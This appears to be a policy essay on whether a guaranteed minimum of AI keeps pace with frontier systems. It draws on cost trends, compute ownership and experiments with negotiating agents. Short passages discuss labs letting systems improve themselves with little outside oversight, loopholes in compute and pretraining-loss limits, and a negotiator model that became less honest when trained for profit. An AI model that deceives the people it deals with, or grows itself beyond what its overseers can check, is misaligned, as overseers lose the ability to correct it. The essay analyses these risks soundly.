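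## Whether the minimum keeps pace with the strongest systems

A law could guarantee everyone a fixed capability, such as an agent that can prepare an ordinary tax return. It could instead guarantee a fixed budget, say $20 a month to spend on AI, or a fixed share of the world's computing capacity. These guarantees might provide the same service on the day the law took effect, but they would provide different service two years later, because AI gets cheaper very fast and the biggest users keep spending more on it.

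### What falling prices do to each guarantee

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. At the average rate, a capability that costs $20 a month today would cost $1.54 after one year and $0.12 after two.

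Providing a fixed level of AI capability to all 342 million Americans at $20 a month each would cost $82 billion a year. As prices fall, the same capability would cost about $490 million a year two years later.

The real savings may be smaller. Prices for a newly reached level of performance fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Benchmark questions are also easier to price than whole jobs. One reader of the article commented that finished work needs retries, checks and often a person to sign it off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the drop in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss.

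Falling prices don't close the gap between a tenant who spends $20 a month on AI and a landlord who spends $20,000. He can buy 1,000 times as much as she can, both before and after the price falls. The ratio gets worse if his budget grows and hers doesn't. Anthropic's spending on compute, for instance, is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With a rival whose budget grows that fast, the three guarantees would look like this after two years:

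| Guarantee | Monthly cost per person | Work of today's quality it buys | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | $0.12 | Same as today | 2,704 times today's |
| Fixed budget | $20 | 169 times as much | 16 times today's |
| Fixed share, if world spending also grows fourfold a year | $320 | 2,704 times as much | Same as today |

Only the fixed share keeps pace, but it becomes very expensive. At $320 a month per person, it would cost $1.3 trillion a year for the United States alone, and many people would sell their share if the law let them. Fourfold growth can't continue for long, but it has already widened the gap considerably. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its compute budget grew from 1.8 million to 167 million times that of someone with $240 a year. Much of that compute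 serves Anthropic's customers, including people with small budgets, so the ratio exaggerates the company's advantage over them.

A fixed budget may also buy less use of the best models each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running frontier-level models rises roughly 3- to 18-fold a year, even though any given level of performance gets cheaper. Suppose $20 a month pays for nine difficult tasks on the best model. If the cost of such a task on each year's best model triples annually, the same budget will pay for three tasks a month next year and one the year after.

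Scarce hardware could widen the gap between the minimum and the strongest systems. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier systems and push ordinary users towards smaller models, although those will keep improving. Capacity has since grown faster than forecast, at least for agents: Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Even a 4.6-fold increase is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

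### An equal share of the world's compute

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By its count, manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. (Goodman cites a similar figure for the group without Meta.) Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022.

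AI companies often use chips that others own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Someone with a fixed share of the world's compute keeps up with the average user, but can still fall behind a company whose compute grows faster than the world total.

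Dividing 20 million chips among eight billion people leaves one for every 400, so each person could use an H100 for 3.6 minutes a day. If governments set aside a tenth of the world's compute and divided it equally, each person would get about 22 seconds a day.

Those few minutes are worth more than they sound, because a chip can serve many users at once:

| Use | Equal share of all compute | Equal share of one-tenth |
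|---|---|---|
| Short answers, late 2025 | Over 200 a day | Over 20 a day |
| Agent steps with a long file, late 2025 | 5 a day | 1 every two days |
| Time with a top agent, chips made 2025–27 | 42 minutes to 3.5 hours a week | 4 to 21 minutes a week |
| Time with a more efficient agent, chips made 2025–27 | 40 hours a week | 4 hours a week |

The figures for late 2025 come from Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Those chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the true totals would be somewhat higher. A short answer here has 1,000 tokens, perhaps 750 words. At each agent step, the model reads 128,000 tokens, about as much as a long book, and writes 1,000.

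The other figures use an estimate from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) that chips produced between 2025 and 2027 could run top agents for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could match the hours of eight billion employees, or one for each person on earth. All these calculations assume that nobody uses the chips for anything else, such as training new models.

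An equal share of one-tenth would therefore give everyone a good chatbot, with twenty answers a day, five times what Nam assumed for each user of South Korea's free service. But on the late-2025 figures, that share would not give a tenant an agent that could work through her lease, her emails and the case law, because the agent could take only one such step every two days. On the 2027 figures, it would provide four hours a week with an efficient agent, which could cover most people's forms, bills and complaints, but no more than a few minutes with the most capable agents.

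Some people already use far more than an equal share. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Assuming a similar ratio of tokens read to tokens written, that is about 15 times what each person would get if everything Nvidia's newest chips could produce were divided equally, and 150 times what each would get if only a tenth of it were.

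### Open-weight and unreleased models

A government could promise everyone the best open-weight model available instead of a fixed level of capability. The minimum would improve whenever somebody published a better one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long people would have to wait for an open-weight model to match a proprietary one, by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score.

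On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters in November, and the gap will grow daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

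Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models trail proprietary ones by about 4.4 months on average, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four. It also expresses the lag as a difference in the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. For proprietary models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The length has doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so the gap may shrink. But Stanford HAI (2026) reports that open models nearly caught up in 2024 and then fell behind again in 2025.

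People who want a model that no provider can withdraw may have to accept a longer lag. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes even in compressed form, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. The best models that fit on a consumer card trail the frontier by up to a year, according to a 2025 review by Epoch AI. A public data centre could run the larger models for everyone, but people would then depend on whoever controlled it.

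All these comparisons are with released models, and Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, someone with an open-weight model that trails the release by three months is six months behind the company.

Outsiders know little about the gap between the minimum and the strongest systems. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves the public unable to judge how far behind the minimum is.

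### Zuckerberg's dilemma

A lead of a few months could become much larger if a lab used its best system to improve that system. Zuckerberg thinks labs must do this to keep up, but in an essay Meta published in August, he also warns that a self-improving system might learn to get "100x or more" intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. It could then have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

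If a lab's system has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, its effective compute is *s* × *k*, and everyone else's is 1 − *s*. The lab has more effective compute than everyone else combined when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If its system is 100 times as efficient, just under 1% of the world's compute is enough. OpenAI was using about 11% of the running total at the end of 2025, roughly half of it for research and training. With that half, it would have needed to be about 17 times as efficient as everyone else.

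Zuckerberg says people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence towards their own goals. He wants AI companies to build so much compute that they can commit most of it to people and still have enough left for self-improvement. However, people could have most of the compute and still direct only a very small share of the intelligence. If people had 80% of the compute and self-improving systems used the other 20% 100 times as efficiently, people would direct less than 4% of the effective total. They would need more than 99% of the compute to keep a majority.

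A lab's efficiency lead matters less if companies quickly build their gains into the models everyone uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a lab three months ahead would get about 1.6 times as much from the same compute, and people with 80% of the compute would still direct about 72% of the effective total. A 100-fold gain would take more than two and a half years, while Zuckerberg says competitors copy innovations within months. The outcome he fears would therefore require much faster progress, or a lab that keeps its methods secret for much longer.

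Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. About 30,000 H100s, roughly 0.2% of the chips running at the end of 2025, could perform that many operations in three months. Someone with plenty of compute but only last year's methods may therefore be much weaker than their share of compute suggests. That share would still be valuable, since Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because researchers need it to test new ideas.

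Zuckerberg doesn't say who would make companies keep their promise to people, and Goodman sums up Zuckerberg's position as "trust us". Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them, but a lab doesn't have to release a system that improves itself internally. For self-improvement, Zuckerberg expects labs to watch their systems' objectives and to "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harm. By his own reasoning, though, a lab that limits self-improvement will lose to one that doesn't, so voluntary promises look weak.

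Cloud providers could help with enforcement, because they can measure how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic rent from them. But Google and Meta own most of the compute their own labs use, so they would be checking themselves. A government inspector could measure all of them, but would still have to decide what counts as serving people. If a bank's agents use half of a data centre, that could count, because the bank's managers are people directing AI towards their goals. Under Zuckerberg's plan to auction extra compute, a few rich customers could control most of the capacity he wants people to have.

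Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some of the information an inspector would need. The company proposes to publish how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research AI performs and how well it oversees its agents. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and verify the figures. These disclosures and checks would show whether a lab was breaking its promise, but someone else would need the power to stop it.

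Kaplan also discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its system much stronger.

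backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, worries that Kaplan's figures undermine international agreements to limit training compute by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters may be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the figures cover most of the Claude models released this year, and that the strongest ones may have used more compute.

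### Tasks with a ceiling

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how far ahead the strongest system is. Once an agent can prepare a correct tax return and claim every deduction its user is entitled to, a more capable system can't produce a better one. The same is true of renewing a passport, translating a letter from a school or checking a phone bill for mistakes.

Suppose a basic agent prepares 80% of tax returns correctly and the best one prepares 98%. A year later, the basic agent reaches 97% and the best one 99.5%. The gap has shrunk from 18 percentage points to 2.5, even if the best agent has improved far more on harder tasks. Soon almost nobody would pay extra for the better agent to prepare their taxes. A fixed level of capability is then enough for this task, even though it falls furthest behind as budgets grow, and it becomes cheap enough for a government to guarantee to everyone.

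There is some evidence that this is already happening with software. Mozilla concludes that open and proprietary models both do the job for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. However, its estimates of how long a task a model can handle are based on a success rate of only 50%. That may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but an agent that gets half of all tax returns wrong would get its users into trouble. A useful guarantee would need much higher reliability, and the last few percentage points may take longer and cost more to achieve than the first fifty.

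Ceilings can also move. A rich taxpayer's system may not only file correctly but also find legal ways to restructure a business so that it pays less tax. An ordinary employee's return would still be correct, but her taxes may rise to replace the lost revenue. A tax authority with better AI may also start to question returns it used to accept, and then she needs an agent that can defend her return as well as prepare it. A stronger system may then be worth paying for again, because it would be working against the authority's AI.

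A guarantee could allow for some of this by specifying a result instead of a model or a sum of money. If the law promised an agent that prepared at least 99 of 100 ordinary tax returns correctly under current rules, the provider would have to improve the agent whenever the rules became harder to follow. Someone would also have to test the agent every year on real returns, including complicated ones from people with several jobs or a small business.

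## Whether a weaker agent still gets its owner a fair bargain

Once a tax return is correct, it can't be improved, but a tenant always wants a lower rent and her landlord a higher one. The rent they settle on depends on how well their agents negotiate and on what each side would get by walking away.

### How an alternative limits the rent

Suppose a landlord could let a flat to somebody else for $1,500 a month, and his tenant would pay up to $2,000 before she moved out. Any rent between those figures suits both of them better than parting, so they are bargaining over $500. If the landlord's bargaining strength *a* is the share of that $500 he manages to get, then

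rent = 1,500 + *a* × (2,000 − 1,500)

At *a* = 0.5, they split the $500 evenly and the rent is $1,750. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for AI negotiators. With a better agent, the landlord might raise *a* to 0.7 and the rent to $1,850.

The tenant could get an equally good negotiator, which would bring *a* back to 0.5 and save her $100. Or her agent could find an equivalent flat for $1,650, including the cost of moving. She would then pay at most $1,650 to stay, and the rent would fall to 1,500 + 0.7 × 150 = $1,605. That would save her $245, although the landlord would still have the better negotiator. His agent can search too, and might find another tenant willing to pay $1,600.

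| Situation | Landlord's strength | Bargaining range | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good agents | 0.5 | $1,500–2,000 | $1,750 |
| Landlord has the better agent | 0.7 | $1,500–2,000 | $1,850 |
| Tenant then finds a flat at $1,650 | 0.7 | $1,500–1,650 | $1,605 |
| Landlord then finds someone who would pay $1,600 | 0.7 | $1,600–1,650 | $1,635 |

Each dollar off the rent of the tenant's best alternative lowers her own rent by *a* dollars, so a good alternative helps most when her agent negotiates badly. A good alternative also makes negotiating skill less important. The difference between a strength of 0.5 and one of 0.7 costs her $100 when the range is $500 wide, but only $30 when it is $150 wide. In some other bargaining models, an alternative only caps the rent, so the landlord would have to match the $1,650 but go no lower. Finding the flat would still save her $200, twice as much as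 having a negotiator as good as the landlord's.

MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that agents can compare thousands of options at once and negotiate with several sellers at the same time. Few tenants have time for that. A basic agent could probably do it nearly as well as the best one, because searching takes more persistence than intelligence, and this is encouraging for a guaranteed minimum.

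But searching only helps if there is a better offer to find. If one company owns every flat in town, the rent stays at $1,850 however well the tenant's agent searches. Much the same happens if landlords don't really compete. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, accusing it of using confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents that kept prices high. Sharp and colleagues warn that pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between companies. Platforms that refuse to deal with users' agents would also keep them from finding alternatives.

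Tenants' agents may also get in each other's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of the same model were given the same information and had to choose between resources with limited capacity. Copies of OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 possible jobs. When each copy received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, apparently because the numbers led them to make different choices. Copies of Anthropic's Haiku all chose the same resource with or without the numbers. If millions of tenants have the same free agent, their agents may all apply for the same flats and overlook others nearby.

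An agent also has to use the alternatives it finds. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested AI models in negotiations where their alternatives and the time they had put them in stronger or weaker positions. Their opening offers mostly ignored these differences, and they tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. An agent like that could find the $1,650 flat and still agree to pay $1,850. The models were from GPT-4.1's generation, so newer ones may do better.

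### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's Slack without further input from their owners.

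Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its top model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents were Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. They did not know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had filled in a survey about the results.

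In the mixed markets, people with Opus made 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four markets, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more per item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates cover only completed deals, so part of the advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better over the same ones.

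Aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Sellers who wanted their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That split could arise by chance, but 28 people are too few to show that people can't tell the difference.

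If people really don't notice when their agent gets them a worse deal, they have no reason to switch to a better one. They are even less likely to notice with rent than with second-hand bikes. A tenant who pays $1,850 doesn't see the $1,750 that another agent would have got her, whereas the participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets side by side.

Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, so it cannot show whether a weak agent is better than none. People haggling for themselves might have got better prices than Haiku did, or they might have ignored most of the 500 items for sale. The participants were also colleagues trading things they could easily do without, so they had less reason to press an advantage than a property company would.

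### How much the weaker side loses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over electronics, vehicles and homes. They used 50 real products and gave the buyer's agent five budgets for each, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, negotiating against itself. Compared with that baseline, buyers with a weaker model paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, while sellers with a weaker model received 6.9% to 14.1% less.

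The choice of agent generally mattered more for sellers. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. A shopper may therefore lose little by using a free agent instead of a premium one, although 2% of the price of a $400,000 house is $8,000. Workers could lose more, because they are the sellers in a wage negotiation.

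The worst agents also made outright mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine newer models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in none. A guarantee could therefore prevent a lot of harm by giving people agents better than the weakest ones, even if it never gave them the strongest.

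Among more capable models, using a better one gave a smaller and less certain advantage. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, a buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% with GPT-5.2 to 35.2% with GPT-5-mini. In the rent example, a change of that size would cost the tenant about $14 a month. Across companies, models' bargaining results did not follow their general ability at all. The top model in Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models. Ordinary test scores are thus a poor guide to which agent bargains well, and a consumer organisation could help people by testing agents on actual negotiations.

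Patience mattered most. The researchers told each agent how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in how much each side got. A landlord with a thousand flats can leave one empty for a month, but a tenant whose lease ends on Friday needs an agreement by then. She can tell her agent to act as if she had plenty of time, but if the landlord waits too, she may have nowhere to live. Savings might help her more than a better agent would.

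Companies also know a lot about their customers, which should help them negotiate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with cheap goods such as rice. In some negotiations, they told only one agent the other's price limit. With all five models, the agent with this information got less than half of the gains, although theory predicts it will get most of them. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers using GPT-5.5 got 59% of the gains and buyers using Claude Opus 4.7 got 69%. The agents without the information made tougher opening offers, and the agents with it conceded more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that AI sellers that know what the buyer wants make concessions without getting anything valuable in return.

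For now, a landlord's agent may make poor use of a detailed file on the tenant, but this probably won't protect tenants for long. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it became better at negotiating and less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together in this way, the two sides' combined gains fell. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that somebody should therefore mediate how people design such agents, so that the agents promote fairness and general welfare as well as their owners' interests.

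### The same agent in different hands

Even identical agents may get very different results for different people. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry on their behalf. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents bargained over the $4,000 difference. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned a bigger bonus for a better price.

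Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, but the results varied at least as much when agents haggled as when people haggled for themselves. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. The instructions people wrote explained far more, and using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and they think it could become a new source of inequality. A government would not remove that inequality by giving everyone the same agent.

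In Project Deal, by contrast, the instructions mostly made no difference, but the model did. This may be because Claude interviewed the participants, so nobody had to write a negotiating strategy. Another possible reason is that the participants worked for an AI company and may all have been good at talking to AI models. If the interviews explain the result, a guaranteed agent should ask its user questions instead of waiting for well-written instructions.

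### A weak agent compared with none

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing people who have an agent with people who don't. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. They played three games and could use a different kind of AI help in each: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that acted for the player. All three used the same model.

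In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, and access to the adviser or the coach raised it by less than 3. Given the number of comparisons, even the delegate's effect could be due to chance. People often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, yet 44% said they would choose the adviser again, while only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

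The delegates also seem to have helped other players. People who made their own moves gained 21.6% more when others in their group used a delegate, probably because the delegates proposed better trades. This is an argument for subsidising agents, since part of the benefit goes to people who don't use them. But the players valued the colours differently, so many trades made both sides better off. When a tenant and her landlord argue about rent, almost every dollar one gains comes from the other. None of these experiments compared how customers with a basic agent and customers with no agent fare against a company with the best one.

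Companies would also change their prices and terms once many customers had agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will make it easier to search for products and agree on contracts, but also predicts congestion and deliberately confusing prices. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates an AI buyer choosing between two firms that can make their prices complicated. The buyer picked the best offer 84% of the time when it had a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it was instead given a verified total price for each offer. Yet once the firms had adjusted their strategies, customers did better with verified totals, even in the outcome worst for them.

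That result disappeared in some variations of the simulation. But it shows how a rule about prices could help customers more than a cleverer agent would, if the rule leads firms to make better offers in the first place.

### Bargaining together

Tenants whose landlord owns every flat in town cannot find a better offer, but they can act together. One tenant who leaves costs him little, because he can let her flat to someone else for $1,500. If 100 tenants left at once, he would struggle to fill the building and might average only $1,200 a flat over the year. With *a* at 0.7, the rent they could negotiate together would be 1,200 + 0.7 × 800 = $1,760, instead of the $1,850 each could negotiate alone. If they also pooled their money for an agent as good as his, the rent would be $1,600.

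The landlord has to believe the tenants' threat, so they need somewhere else to go or a legal right to withhold their rent together. They also have to resist separate offers. Suppose the landlord promises a rent of $1,700 to the first 30 tenants who sign. Those 30 would pay less than the $1,760 they could expect from the joint negotiation, and the other 70 would have a weaker threat. An agent that faithfully served a single tenant might well advise her to sign. The tenants' agents could draft a binding agreement to prevent this, but a court would have to enforce it.

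How much workers gain by bargaining together depends on whether the employer can replace them all. An employer who can easily replace one worker, but not 100, has a reason to offer all of them more. But if an AI system can do each job for $2,000 a month, the employer won't pay much more than that, whether the workers bargain alone or together. Tenants are in a better position, because a landlord who wants rent needs tenants. US antitrust law exempts employees' unions but generally not independent contractors, so agents that agreed on a minimum fare for 10,000 self-employed drivers could expose those drivers to lawsuits.

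Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that agents will make collective bargaining almost effortless. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy and inexpensive. Today, 10,000 people living near a factory can hardly find one another and agree on terms. Krier imagines their agents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one price for accepting the pollution, like a "digital union". In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) describes a similar vision, in which agents mobilise, negotiate and verify agreements for people at low cost.

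People without an agent would be left out, so Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists provide a baseline agent, much as courts provide public defenders. Governments could hand out vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, or give everyone a basic allocation of compute. Krier suggests a combination might work best, in which people get some compute to use as they like and extra support for legal representation and democratic participation, but not for parking disputes.

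This proposal sets a minimum but no maximum. Krier expects agents to become so cheap that inequality will matter less, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That comparison may not hold for agents that bargain against each other, since people rarely use their phones that way.

Krier also proposes a way to handle a resident who demands an absurd sum before agreeing to a new building. Neighbours would form a bargaining club, and each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. Software would combine these figures into a single offer to the developer, and all members would get the same price. Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy, because someone who exaggerates risks losing the deal without increasing their own payment.

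That holds for most members, but not for the one whose figure sets the price. Suppose ten residents have minimum prices of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and all of them must agree. If everyone gets the same price, the developer has to pay each of them $10,000, or $100,000 in total, although their minimums add up to only $55,000. A developer willing to pay only $80,000 would give up. If the developer seems willing to pay $120,000, the most demanding resident has a reason to claim that she needs $12,000. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyers and sellers keep their limits private, no voluntary scheme can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through, and this remains true when faster agents do the bargaining.

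Krier accepts that a state would still have to enforce agreements and decide who starts with which rights. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the cash. A tenant with a legal right to stay bargains from a much stronger position than one the landlord can evict at a month's notice, whatever agents they have.

### One agent each or one for everyone

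Krier's coalitions would consist of many agents that each serve a different person. In experiments by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, such groups often worked badly. They simulated groups of users who had to share a token budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In one version, a single agent acted for everybody. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could send each other messages. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

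| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue | Share of best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with information arriving in pieces | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

A single agent handling group orders and bookings fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Among the separate agents, the request nearly always reached the one that completed the order, but often only after it had acted.

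For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups sharing a token budget grew from 4 to 16 users. If so few agents act in a group of 16, a coalition of 10,000 is unlikely to organise itself in a nanosecond.

The researchers also found remedies. In the token-budget experiment, they added an agent with no tasks to lead the others. Groups with a leader did better at every size, and groups of 4 and 8 beat the single agent if the leader had instructions to put the most valuable work first. In the clinic, clearer rules for booking urgent patients and using information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts but stopped agents from completing an order until they had read their messages. Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of these reruns, compared with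 46% of reruns without the change.

The agents in these experiments only had to divide something among their users. A tenants' association also has an opponent, the landlord, who tries to make separate deals with members while they are trying to agree on whose repairs come first and how long to hold out for a lower rent. The landlord may have a single agent with one aim, which is the advantage Kulveit expects companies to have over their customers.

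For pooled bargaining, a tenants' association or trade union would therefore probably need its own agent in addition to its members' agents, with the authority to negotiate for them and enough compute to do it. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens. That is about 46 million per scenario, or more than four people's monthly allowances of 10 million tokens each.

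A leader also makes decisions at some members' expense. In the software queue, teams did especially well when the leader began by announcing whose change would have to wait. In a tenants' association, the member who has to wait could be the one with the leaking ceiling. Members would want to be able to choose and replace the person who instructs the association's agent, as they can with union officials. Their own agents could monitor the association's agent and warn a tenant if it keeps moving her repairs to the end of the list.

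## Whether a weaker agent can protect its owner

A landlord who can't negotiate the rent he wants may file for eviction instead, and a thief doesn't negotiate at all. The tenant or the theft victim then has no offer to refuse and can only defend herself. A weaker agent may help her a lot in one such conflict and hardly at all in another, depending on how much the relative strength of the two sides matters.

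### Two models of conflict

The earlier model of a lawsuit was a ratio contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the weaker side puts in *r* and the stronger side *R*, then

weaker side's chance = *r* / (*r* + *R*)

If the weaker side puts in 1 unit of effort against 100, its chance of winning is 1/101, or about 1%. Multiplying both efforts by ten doesn't change that chance, but doubling only the weaker side's effort raises it to about 2%.

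Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. They often raise each side's effort to a power *m*, which measures how much an advantage counts. If *m* is 0.5, a side with 1 unit of effort against 100 wins 9% of the time. If *m* is 2, it wins about once in 10,000 attempts. *m* is small when a judge can read the lease and see at once who is right.

A threshold defence either holds or fails, and while it holds, extra attacking strength achieves very little. Encryption is the clearest example. An attacker who tests a billion billion keys a second needs about 5 trillion years on average to guess a 128-bit key. With 100 times as many computers, he still needs about 54 billion years. The key's owner is protected even if her computer is weaker than his and she doesn't know how powerful his is. But if he finds a method much better than guessing, she may lose all her protection at once.

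### Finding flaws in software

Attackers exploit mistakes in software or deceive its users more often than they break encryption, which rarely happens. Suppose a program has 200 serious flaws and its developer's AI finds 95% of them. Ten remain after the repairs. An attacker whose AI finds half of those has five ways in, and he needs only one. If the developer's AI finds every flaw that the attacker's AI can find, the repairs leave the attacker with no flaw to exploit.

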